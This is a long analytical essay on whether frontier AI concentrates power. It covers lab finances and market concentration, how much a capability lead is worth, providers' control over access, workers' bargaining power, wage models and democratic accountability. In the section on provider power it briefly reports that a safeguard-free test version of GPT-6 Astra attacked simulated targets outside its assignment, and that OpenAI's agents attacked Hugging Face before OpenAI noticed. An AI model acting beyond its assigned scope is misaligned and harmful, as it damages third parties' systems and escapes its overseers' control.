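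Reliable revenue figures are only starting to appear. Anthropic first disclosed its full finances publicly in the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of half-year figures, so the 2026 number should be treated as unaudited. The $80.7 billion loss for the same half-year is a poor measure of the business because most of it came from an accounting charge that grew as Anthropic's valuation rose.

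OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, and has published no comparable accounts. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September. That figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a whole year, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. The largest sums are for spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. These plans are also unaudited.

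### What favours the largest providers

Training costs are the main economic reason to expect concentration. Korinek and Vipra point out that a developer pays to train a model once, regardless of how many customers it serves, while each answer costs little to produce. The company with the most customers can therefore spend the least on training per customer. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer that sells to one industry can enter others cheaply.

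Suppose customers will pay the whole industry $10 billion more than it costs to run the models. If training a competitive model costs $1 billion, ten companies can recover their investment, but only two can if the cost rises to $5 billion and the market does not grow. Korinek and Vipra see rising training costs as a growing pressure towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. In 2024 they expected the market to grow too, but could not tell whether it would grow faster than this spending.

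Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were four times as high, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. A market growing at that rate could support more companies, but few newcomers could find backers for computing contracts as large as Anthropic's. The contracts named in its prospectus total about $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

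Money alone may not be enough to compete, because chips and electricity are scarce. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. A company with a connected data centre therefore has something its rivals can't quickly buy. Akimitsu also explains why suppliers often have more leverage from refusing to sell than from raising prices. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price adds only 0.1 per cent to that cost, but losing access to the input stops production. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is a tiny part of their cost, but China produces about 99 per cent of the primary supply and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Governments and foreign manufacturers, rather than AI providers, thus hold some of the strongest leverage over AI.

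Companies also own parts of one another. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon in Anthropic. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI while developing competing models. By April 2026 the partnership was no longer exclusive, according to a report in Cen and colleagues' dataset, and the warning had not come true. Investment also does not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while its seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Anthropic depends on other technology companies more as suppliers than as investors, since it buys computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which also develop models. Buying from several rivals at least prevents any one of them from shutting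 it down.

Customers may stay with a provider because switching is a nuisance, even if a rival's model is better. Korinek and Vipra list this inertia among the forces that let a few digital platforms take over their markets. Anthropic's prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Lock-in could explain this, but so could improvements in the product. Korinek and Vipra think AI models lack the strongest force behind the platforms, which is that each new user makes the service more valuable to the others.

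The most worrying force toward concentration is unique to AI. The laboratory with the best models can use them in its own research and widen its lead over its rivals, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". This could end in a large monopoly if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. Anthropic evidently takes the possibility seriously. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, using AI to improve AI is the core of the company's business plan, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

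### Rivals keep catching up

So far no laboratory has pulled away from the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of these changes were between models from the same laboratory. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4's release. Epoch AI also found that the top score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Faster progress has coincided with frequent changes of leader, which is evidence against the feedback loop operating today, though it may still come to matter as AI takes over more of the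 research.

According to Epoch AI, every model to take the lead since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, because customers can run them without the developer's permission. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months. The conversion from points to months is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. Anyone can download the weights, but running them for millions of people still requires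 the same scarce chips.

Prices have fallen as well. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. OpenAI cut its price per token of output by 92 per cent within 20 months of releasing GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs. Customers may not pay less overall, because newer models may use many more tokens on each task. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 8 per cent of its revenue. A monopolist would normally earn a higher margin, but companies that later dominated their markets have often accepted low profits while they grew.

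Naam (2026) relies on this kind of evidence in *Plural AI* to argue that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. He thinks that switching costs can stay close to zero and that competition among closed providers already makes a monopoly less likely, with open weights as a further check. His case is persuasive for a programmer who can choose another model from a menu, but less so for a hospital or ministry that has spent years building its procedures around one provider.

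### What a lead is worth

A short lead could matter much more if AI progress accelerated. If capability doubles every *T* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's capability, so the same lead gives a larger advantage as *T* shrinks.

| Lead (*L*) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
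| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |

Globaia reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles about every four months. By that measure, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks twice as long as its rival can. If the length doubled every month instead, the same four-month lead would let it complete tasks 16 times as long. Takeoff speed matters so much to people who worry about concentration because a gap that customers hardly notice today could become very large even if the leader gets no further ahead in time.

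The formula applies when everyone speeds up together. If only the leader does, the gap widens further. Suppose the leader has a twofold advantage and starts doubling its capability every month, while its rival still takes four months to double. After four months the leader has improved 16-fold and the rival twofold, so the advantage has grown from twofold to 16-fold. At its old pace, the rival would need another 16 months to reach the level the leader has at that point. Published comparisons could also understate the lead, because they cover released models, and a laboratory may be using a better one internally.

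A 16-fold lead in capability does not translate into a 16-fold lead in political power. The size of the lead depends on how capability is measured. Epoch's index rises roughly in a straight line over time and has no meaningful zero, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable. Even a good measure of capability leaves out how many copies of a model a company can run, and a company with a weaker model but more chips might do more work in total.

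Political power also depends on what others can withhold. A company with very capable AI still needs electricity, permits, bank accounts and customers, and a government can cut off several of these. A model that can complete tasks 16 times as long does not give its company 16 times as much influence over a legislature. A small advantage may be decisive, though, if it crosses a threshold, for example if only one company's model can break into a well-defended network. The formula shows how a technical lead could grow, but not how its owner would turn it into control over others.

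### Power that market share does not measure

An AI provider can keep its strongest model from the public. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

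There was good reason for caution. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. But the same tools can help organisations find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and those outside the small group have to wait for access. Naam expects attacks to worsen in the near term and argues that defenders need broad access. OpenAI says it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. No American statute determines who should get such tools first, so a private company decides, and its decision affects the security of other people's networks.

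Early access can also be an ordinary commercial favour. OpenAI gave selected companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before its public release. Korinek and Vipra note that this put those companies ahead of their competitors. The advantage would be greater with a model that could do most of a company's work.

A provider can also cut off a customer. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor makes a popular AI tool for programmers, and its new owner also develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. The decision shows that a company can lose an important input because of who buys it, even if it has done nothing wrong. But companies in other industries often refuse to supply a rival too, so the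 decision is little evidence of lawless power. How much a cutoff hurts a customer depends on its alternatives. Cursor could turn to other providers, and it had about 11 weeks' notice. Carvalho's fear that AI companies could punish a disfavoured firm or country assumes that nobody can replace the provider, which was far from true for Cursor.

Providers also decide which requests their models refuse, how the models treat disputed political questions and whose instructions take priority. A single change can affect millions of people, who have no vote on it and no right of appeal. In Social Europe, Fortunato argues that decisions about design, access and pricing give providers a role in governing that once belonged to public institutions. "Governing" seems too strong a word for a chatbot that a dissatisfied user can replace within minutes, but it is more apt when people have to use a system that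 somebody else chose. Korinek and Vipra describe American hospitals where nurses may override an algorithm's assessment if a doctor approves, but face penalties if the algorithm turns out to have been right. Nurses in that position may follow the algorithm even when they believe it is wrong, which gives its designer influence over the patient's care.

AI providers know more than the officials who supervise them. They hold the records of what their models did in testing, what their unreleased models can do and what their contracts contain. Cen and colleagues had to reconstruct the industry's relationships from news articles and press releases, and about 80 per cent of the ties they found in a given month appeared in only one document. Reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026 ranged from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion. Regulators can demand documents that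 researchers can't, but they need to know what to ask for. They may also be reluctant to press a supplier they rely on. In Cen and colleagues' dataset, American federal agencies and the military appear mainly as buyers, near the end of the supply chain.

The gap between what AI companies know and what outsiders know has limits. The British institute tested Astra before its release, with safeguards switched off, so at least one government knew things that the public did not. Providers also don't always know what their own systems are doing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI only realised that they were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

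### What competition policy, audits and public computing could change

Competition policy can do most where concentration comes from deals between companies. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra describe such arrangements as acquisitions by proxy and want antitrust authorities to be able to block them in advance. They also suggest common technical standards to make switching easier, limits on exclusive contracts between cloud companies and developers, and a duty to treat similar customers alike, as electricity companies must. Existing law can cover some AI products. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business a status that allows stricter regulation, including of its AI-generated answers.

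A duty to treat customers alike might have helped Cursor. But American courts rarely force a company to deal with a rival, and they would probably ask whether Cursor had an adequate alternative. The presence of several strong providers would weaken its case. A larger limit, Akimitsu points out, is that American antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated suppliers, which are foreign companies or state-controlled industries. Governments try to influence them with export controls and subsidies instead.

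Some remedies also conflict with safety. Korinek and Vipra would require laboratories to share research results and quickly give outsiders access to their best tools, in order to weaken the intelligence feedback loop. With Astra, this would have spread the capabilities that OpenAI was trying to contain. More competitors may also make developers less cautious, as happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race.

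Audits address the gap in knowledge. An auditor with access to internal models and test records could check whether a developer's safety claims are true, whether it applies its access rules consistently and whether it is holding back a much stronger model. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could learn far more than from a published report. The prospectus shows what compulsory disclosure can achieve, since a company that had kept most of its finances private had to publish them to sell shares. But securities law protects investors and does not require a company to reveal everything a legislature might want to know about its models. An audit also changes little unless a regulator can see the findings and act on them.

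Public computing would help train people who can interpret those findings. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022, partly because companies have the chips that researchers need. They suggest more public funding for university researchers, along the lines of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing and data. With enough chips, universities could study open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier and train experts who don't depend on a provider for their living. A public laboratory that could compete at the frontier would be much harder to build. Anthropic's named computing contracts come to about $637 billion, and a government trying to match them would have to buy most of its chips from the same few suppliers.

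## Do workers lose bargaining power?

Employees can restrain a company because it needs their cooperation. They can quit, strike, refuse an order or tell outsiders what their employer is doing. A worker's bargaining power depends on how much the employer would lose from these actions compared with what she would lose. If AI can do her work, the employer has less to lose.

A worker's threat to quit can weaken even if her employer never installs the AI. Suppose she produces $100,000 a year for a firm that cannot replace her, and her next-best job pays $60,000. If she and the firm split the $40,000 difference evenly, she earns $80,000. Now suppose software could do the same job for $75,000. The firm could make $25,000 without her, so only $15,000 is left to split, and her pay falls to $67,500. Once the software costs less than $60,000, no wage suits both sides. AI could also strengthen her position,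 for example by letting her start a business that competes with her employer.

Workers can refuse improper orders or expose them only if they are involved in the work. An insurer that wants to reject valid claims needs staff who are willing to reject them. If software processes the claims, no claims staff are there to object or call a journalist. The software may keep better records than the staff did, but the employer controls those records. Engineers could build software that refuses improper orders, though the company that makes or buys it would decide what counts as improper.

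### When a strike stops everything

Automation can make a strike by the remaining workers more powerful. If a firm has 100 workers who each do 1 per cent of its tasks, and AI takes over 70 per cent of the tasks and leaves 30 workers, their leverage depends on whether the AI's work is usable without theirs. In a translation agency where AI handles 70 of every 100 documents and people handle the rest, the tasks are separable and a strike stops 30 per cent of output. In a pharmacy where software prepares every prescription but a pharmacist must approve it, the human task is indispensable and a strike stops all output. Each striking pharmacist then accounts for 3.3 per cent of the lost output, compared with 1 per cent before the AI arrived, while the 70 people who lost their jobs no longer have any work to withhold.

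This extra leverage may not last, because a firm that depends on 30 people has a strong reason to automate their work too or train substitutes. The state can also intervene. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking illegally and kept a reduced flight schedule running with supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers.

Still, strikes have won limits on automation. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from treating AI-generated text as "source material". American dockworkers struck in 2024 for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They did not get it, but their employers agreed not to introduce fully automated equipment. Both groups bargained while their employers still needed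 them, which is probably the best time to bargain. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, so most workers have no organisation that could do the same.

### A model of wages on the way to AGI

Across a whole economy, workers' leverage depends on whether there is still enough work that only people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this question in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI strictly, as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they interpret as the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity at any time, and this level rises as technology improves.

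Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either does a task equally well. As long as Φ is below *K*/(*K* + *L*), labour is scarce. People do only the tasks that machines can't, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. Above that point, there are too few tasks that only people can do to employ everyone. Some people have to compete with machines at tasks both can do, and the wage for a unit of labour falls to what a unit of capital earns.

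In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are equal amounts of capital and labour, and more of one task can only partly make up for a shortage of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and output before automation is 1, then output is *Y* = 1/[Φ² + (1 − Φ)²] and the wage is *Y*²(1 − Φ)². These formulas hold until machines can do half of all tasks.

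| Tasks machines can do (Φ) | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.60 | 1.44 | 90% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Wages rise at first because machines make everything that complements human work more plentiful. Wages peak at about 29 per cent automation, then decline as displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Labour's share of income falls from the start, even while wages are rising.

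More capital delays the point at which wages start to fall, but can make the fall steeper. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks that substitute poorly for one another, total wages grow until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. They then drop by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent. Workers would have little warning, because their pay would rise fastest shortly before it fell.

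Wages over time therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, and enough very complex ones remain, capital can keep pace and wages can rise forever. If there is an upper limit, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. Wages collapse in both cases, while output grows up to ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts growth in that scenario at about 2 per cent a year. In another scenario, wages collapse when a burst of automation outpaces investment, but recover once capital catches up, because a long tail of difficult tasks remains.

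Earlier technologies created jobs nobody had foreseen, but Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old tasks. For example, writing instructions for an AI model involves defining a goal, drafting, reading and judging, which people did long before AI. If machines could do each of these tasks, they could do the new job too. This argument is persuasive for AGI as they define it, but it doesn't establish how long people would keep the tasks that less capable AI can't do. A society could also reserve certain jobs for people, such as judge or priest, and in their model enough of these jobs would keep wages growing.

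The model is a limited guide to power. Korinek and Suh took the periods of 20 and five years from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A "collapse" means that workers lose their advantage over machines, and in the table it leaves them no poorer than before automation. A single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, so the model can't show what would happen to people who own nothing. It also leaves out unions and individual bargaining. But a threat to quit is more credible when other employers offer good wages, so a general collapse in wages would weaken that threat in every workplace at once.

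### Young workers and the remote-work explanation

The best evidence so far that AI has weakened workers concerns people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

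Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay did not adjust. People who have a job have therefore lost less than those looking for their first one, although a young employee with fewer openings elsewhere is in a worse position to ask for a raise. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, which a general slowdown would not obviously produce.

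However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured what AI caused. In their main regression, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimate drops to 9 points when they control for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points with a standard error of 5.7, which no longer differs reliably from zero. Education may explain the decline instead of AI, or it may be part of how AI causes the decline, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

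Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work for the fall in junior hiring. They argue that it makes beginners harder to supervise and teach, so firms prefer people who already know the job. AI and remote work affect mostly the same occupations, such as software development, so their effects are hard to separate. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analyse both together, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often disappears. Firms and regions that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer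 juniors later.

The timing also supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that remote work had contributed to young graduates' difficulties, but thought AI might play a larger part in future (Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung*, 2026). The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in remote-work occupations and no consistent harm from exposure to AI (summarised in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

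This does not settle the matter. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work alone, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler also track the junior share of new hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues track how many young people firms employ. If a firm cut hiring equally at every level, the junior share of its new hires might not change, but it would soon employ fewer young people, because they depend most on new hiring. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on the wider labour market. The two explanations may also be connected. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into digital tasks that software could then take over.

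Among recent American graduates as a whole, 5.6 per cent were unemployed and 42 per cent were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). But unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* therefore suggests that AI is probably not the main cause of the rise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that national studies in Denmark and the United States have found no clear effect of AI on total employment. AI has probably reduced hiring in some junior occupations, but the evidence does not show a general loss of bargaining power.

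### Labour's share of income

The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, looks worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0 per cent of American output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. The bureau had earlier estimated the second-quarter share of 2026 at 52.9 and then 52.8 per cent, but it has since revised its data, so the third-quarter figure does not show a recovery.

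Much of that decline came before generative AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, and more recently to automation and potentially AI. Workers have not become poorer on average. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, so employers kept more of the gain. Wages also rise while workers' share falls in the upper rows of Korinek and Suh's example, but two decades of declining unions would produce the same pattern.

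Many employees still seem able to leave their jobs. In September 2026 about 3.4 million Americans quit, roughly twice the 1.6 million who were dismissed or laid off, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). People seldom resign without somewhere to go. But fear of AI can weaken workers' bargaining power even before AI can replace them. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) notes that talk of AI destroying jobs has been used to justify layoffs. An employee who believes she will soon be replaceable may accept less, whether or not she is right.

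### Monitoring and algorithmic management

AI can also change the balance of power between employers and the workers they keep. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, is already widespread. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) and found that 90 per cent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 40 per cent in Japan. Much of this is ordinary software that doesn't need frontier AI. An essay in IPS Journal goes further and claims that AI's most common uses today are "replacing workers and controlling those who remain", but it offers no figures, and many people use AI for other tasks, such as writing emails.

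Workers usually know more than their managers about how to do a job and how long it takes, which gives them leverage. Monitoring transfers some of this knowledge to the employer, who can use it to raise quotas or train a replacement. Monitoring can also reveal who is organising. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, scored its stores by their risk of unionising.

It is less clear whether monitoring makes people work better. A meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022), covering 94 samples and about 23,000 people, found no improvement in performance on average and a small increase in stress. Results differ a good deal between workplaces. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff, and found that theft fell by 22 per cent and revenue rose by about 7 per cent. But in a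 Chinese phone factory, Ethan Bernstein found that production lines behind a curtain were 10 to 15 per cent more productive, because workers felt free to use shortcuts they had been hiding from their managers. An employer might still want monitoring that doesn't raise output if it makes workers easier to discipline.

Lawmakers have concentrated on firing. California bans employers from leaving a dismissal entirely to AI. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 as too broad. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It also forbids platforms from processing personal data to predict whether someone will join a union, which protects workers' bargaining power more directly. Since February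 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most software that infers employees' emotions.

Human involvement in a dismissal can be a formality. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing several drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Careful human review gives a worker a fairer hearing but not more power. In most American states, a manager who has read the file can still dismiss someone for almost any reason that is not discriminatory or otherwise illegal.

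### Employees of AI companies

Staff at AI companies have unusual leverage. Few people can train a frontier model, rivals compete to hire them, and they see unreleased systems before regulators do. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025.

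Workers at AI companies do not always use their leverage to restrain their employer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because the company would have been nearly worthless without them. It also defeated the nonprofit board that was supposed to oversee the company. Many employees stood to profit at the time from a planned sale of their shares.

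Staff have also asked for restraint, as in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. People who sign a letter give up less than those who resign, but they keep working, so the letter puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't expect them to leave. Staff who resign withdraw their labour, and their departure can inform the public. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, said when he left in 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". But a resignation also removes a critic from the company. The race makes the choice harder, since a researcher who moves to a competitor speeds up that company's work, and one who leaves the industry no longer sees what is happening in it.

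Workers who criticise their employer can lose money. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten former employees' shares if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. The company withdrew the terms after journalists revealed them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids the largest developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Other laws protect people who report crimes. But none of these laws might protect an engineer who reported that her company was lawfully adjusting its model to favour a politician.

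This check could disappear if AI does the research. A laboratory whose AI agents write the code and run the experiments would lose little when a researcher resigned, and fewer people would be in a position to notice misconduct. The few who remained might hold more power than today's staff if their approval were indispensable, as with the pharmacists. A company could give them this power by requiring several employees to authorise each large training run, but a legal requirement would be safer because the company could abolish its own rule.

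### What the race adds

Little of the evidence on jobs and wages isolates the effect of the race to AGI. The American labour share was falling long before the race began, and a firm that installs AI to save money would do so whichever laboratory built it first. Junior hiring has also weakened in Canada and Australia, where no company leads the race, although employers there can buy the same models. To measure the effect of the race, economists would need to know how the labour market would look if the same technology had arrived more slowly.

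The race is most likely to affect workers by changing the speed of automation, but this could raise or lower wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers lose when automation outpaces investment. Competition among laboratories speeds up automation, but it also attracts hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. They find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains but would sacrifice a growing part of potential output. A government that believes it is racing China would find that loss hard to accept.

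A government might limit automation to protect workers with enough leverage. In December 2024 Donald Trump sided against port automation with the dockworkers, whose strike two months earlier had shut ports from Maine to Texas. He said the savings came nowhere near the harm to American workers. Unemployed graduates would find it much harder to win similar support because they have no work to withhold.

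## Would governments still answer to citizens they no longer need?

Governments, like employers, depend on people's work. Workers pay much of the tax, soldiers and police enforce the state's orders, and officials carry out its decisions. On one influential view of democracy, rulers granted ordinary people rights because they needed this cooperation and people could refuse it. If AI could do the work and bring in the revenue, rulers would lose a reason to listen to citizens, even if elections continued.

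This worry is central to Dean Ball's September 2026 essay, the first on OpenAI's new blog, AI Futures. Ball helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI, and he writes that the views are his own. He argues that political power has always required the consent of soldiers, police, bureaucrats and taxpayers. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could run much of the bureaucracy, and data centres could supply the taxes. The people might then have a small seat at the negotiating table, "or perhaps none at all". Ball considers the concentration of power the most serious long-run risk from AI.

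### Why an elite might share power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the argument its best-known formal version, most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority. Occasionally, perhaps in a recession or after a lost war, the majority can organise well enough to threaten a revolution. Let θ be the elite's share of national income and μ the share that a revolution would destroy. The majority has 1 − θ without a revolution and 1 − μ after one, so it gains by rebelling if θ > μ. For example, if the elite takes 60 per cent of income and a revolution destroys 40 per cent, the majority's income rises from 40 to 60 per cent of the original total.

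The elite can respond with money, repression or the vote. Money is the simplest concession, but everyone knows that the elite can stop paying once the protests end. Granting the vote makes the promise of continued payment believable, because the majority can then set taxes even when there is no unrest. But a ruler under constant threat may never have to grant it, since he always has a reason to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before its parliament controlled the government.

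Suppose the elite would lose 20 by sharing power and 30 by repressing the majority, so it shares power. If automation then cuts the loss from repression to 10, the elite represses the majority instead, even though people are just as poor and angry as before.

AI can also change the cost of concessions. If it made a country so rich that a comfortable income for everyone cost the elite only 5, the elite would rather pay than repress. But people would have an allowance instead of a vote, and the allowance would be secure only while they remained a threat.

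The example also starts with an elite that already rules. In an established democracy, the elite already bears the cost of 20 and would have to defeat the courts and end free elections before repression could save it 10 a year. If taking power cost 60, the elite would need six years to recover the money, and a failed attempt might ruin it. Existing democracies are therefore safer than the first calculation implies, unless AI also makes taking power cheaper.

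Historical evidence partly supports the model. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England smashed threshing machines during the Swing riots. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the following year. But Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found conflict between rich and poor in only a little over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000.

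People have power over a ruler when they can withhold something the ruler needs, which takes some freedom to leave or organise as well as useful work. Being needed is not enough on its own. Plantation owners needed slaves but denied them rights. When labour became scarce across Europe after the Black Death, many western peasants won better terms, while eastern lords eventually bound theirs more tightly to the land. In Qatar today, foreigners do most of the work and cannot vote, whereas citizens, whose labour matters much less, receive generous benefits. The worry about AI is still justified, because citizens of democracies now have both the freedom and the useful work, and would lose the work.

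### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument from votes to public investment. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. A state that taxes a varied economy earns more when its citizens are healthy and educated, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, so better schools add little to its revenue.

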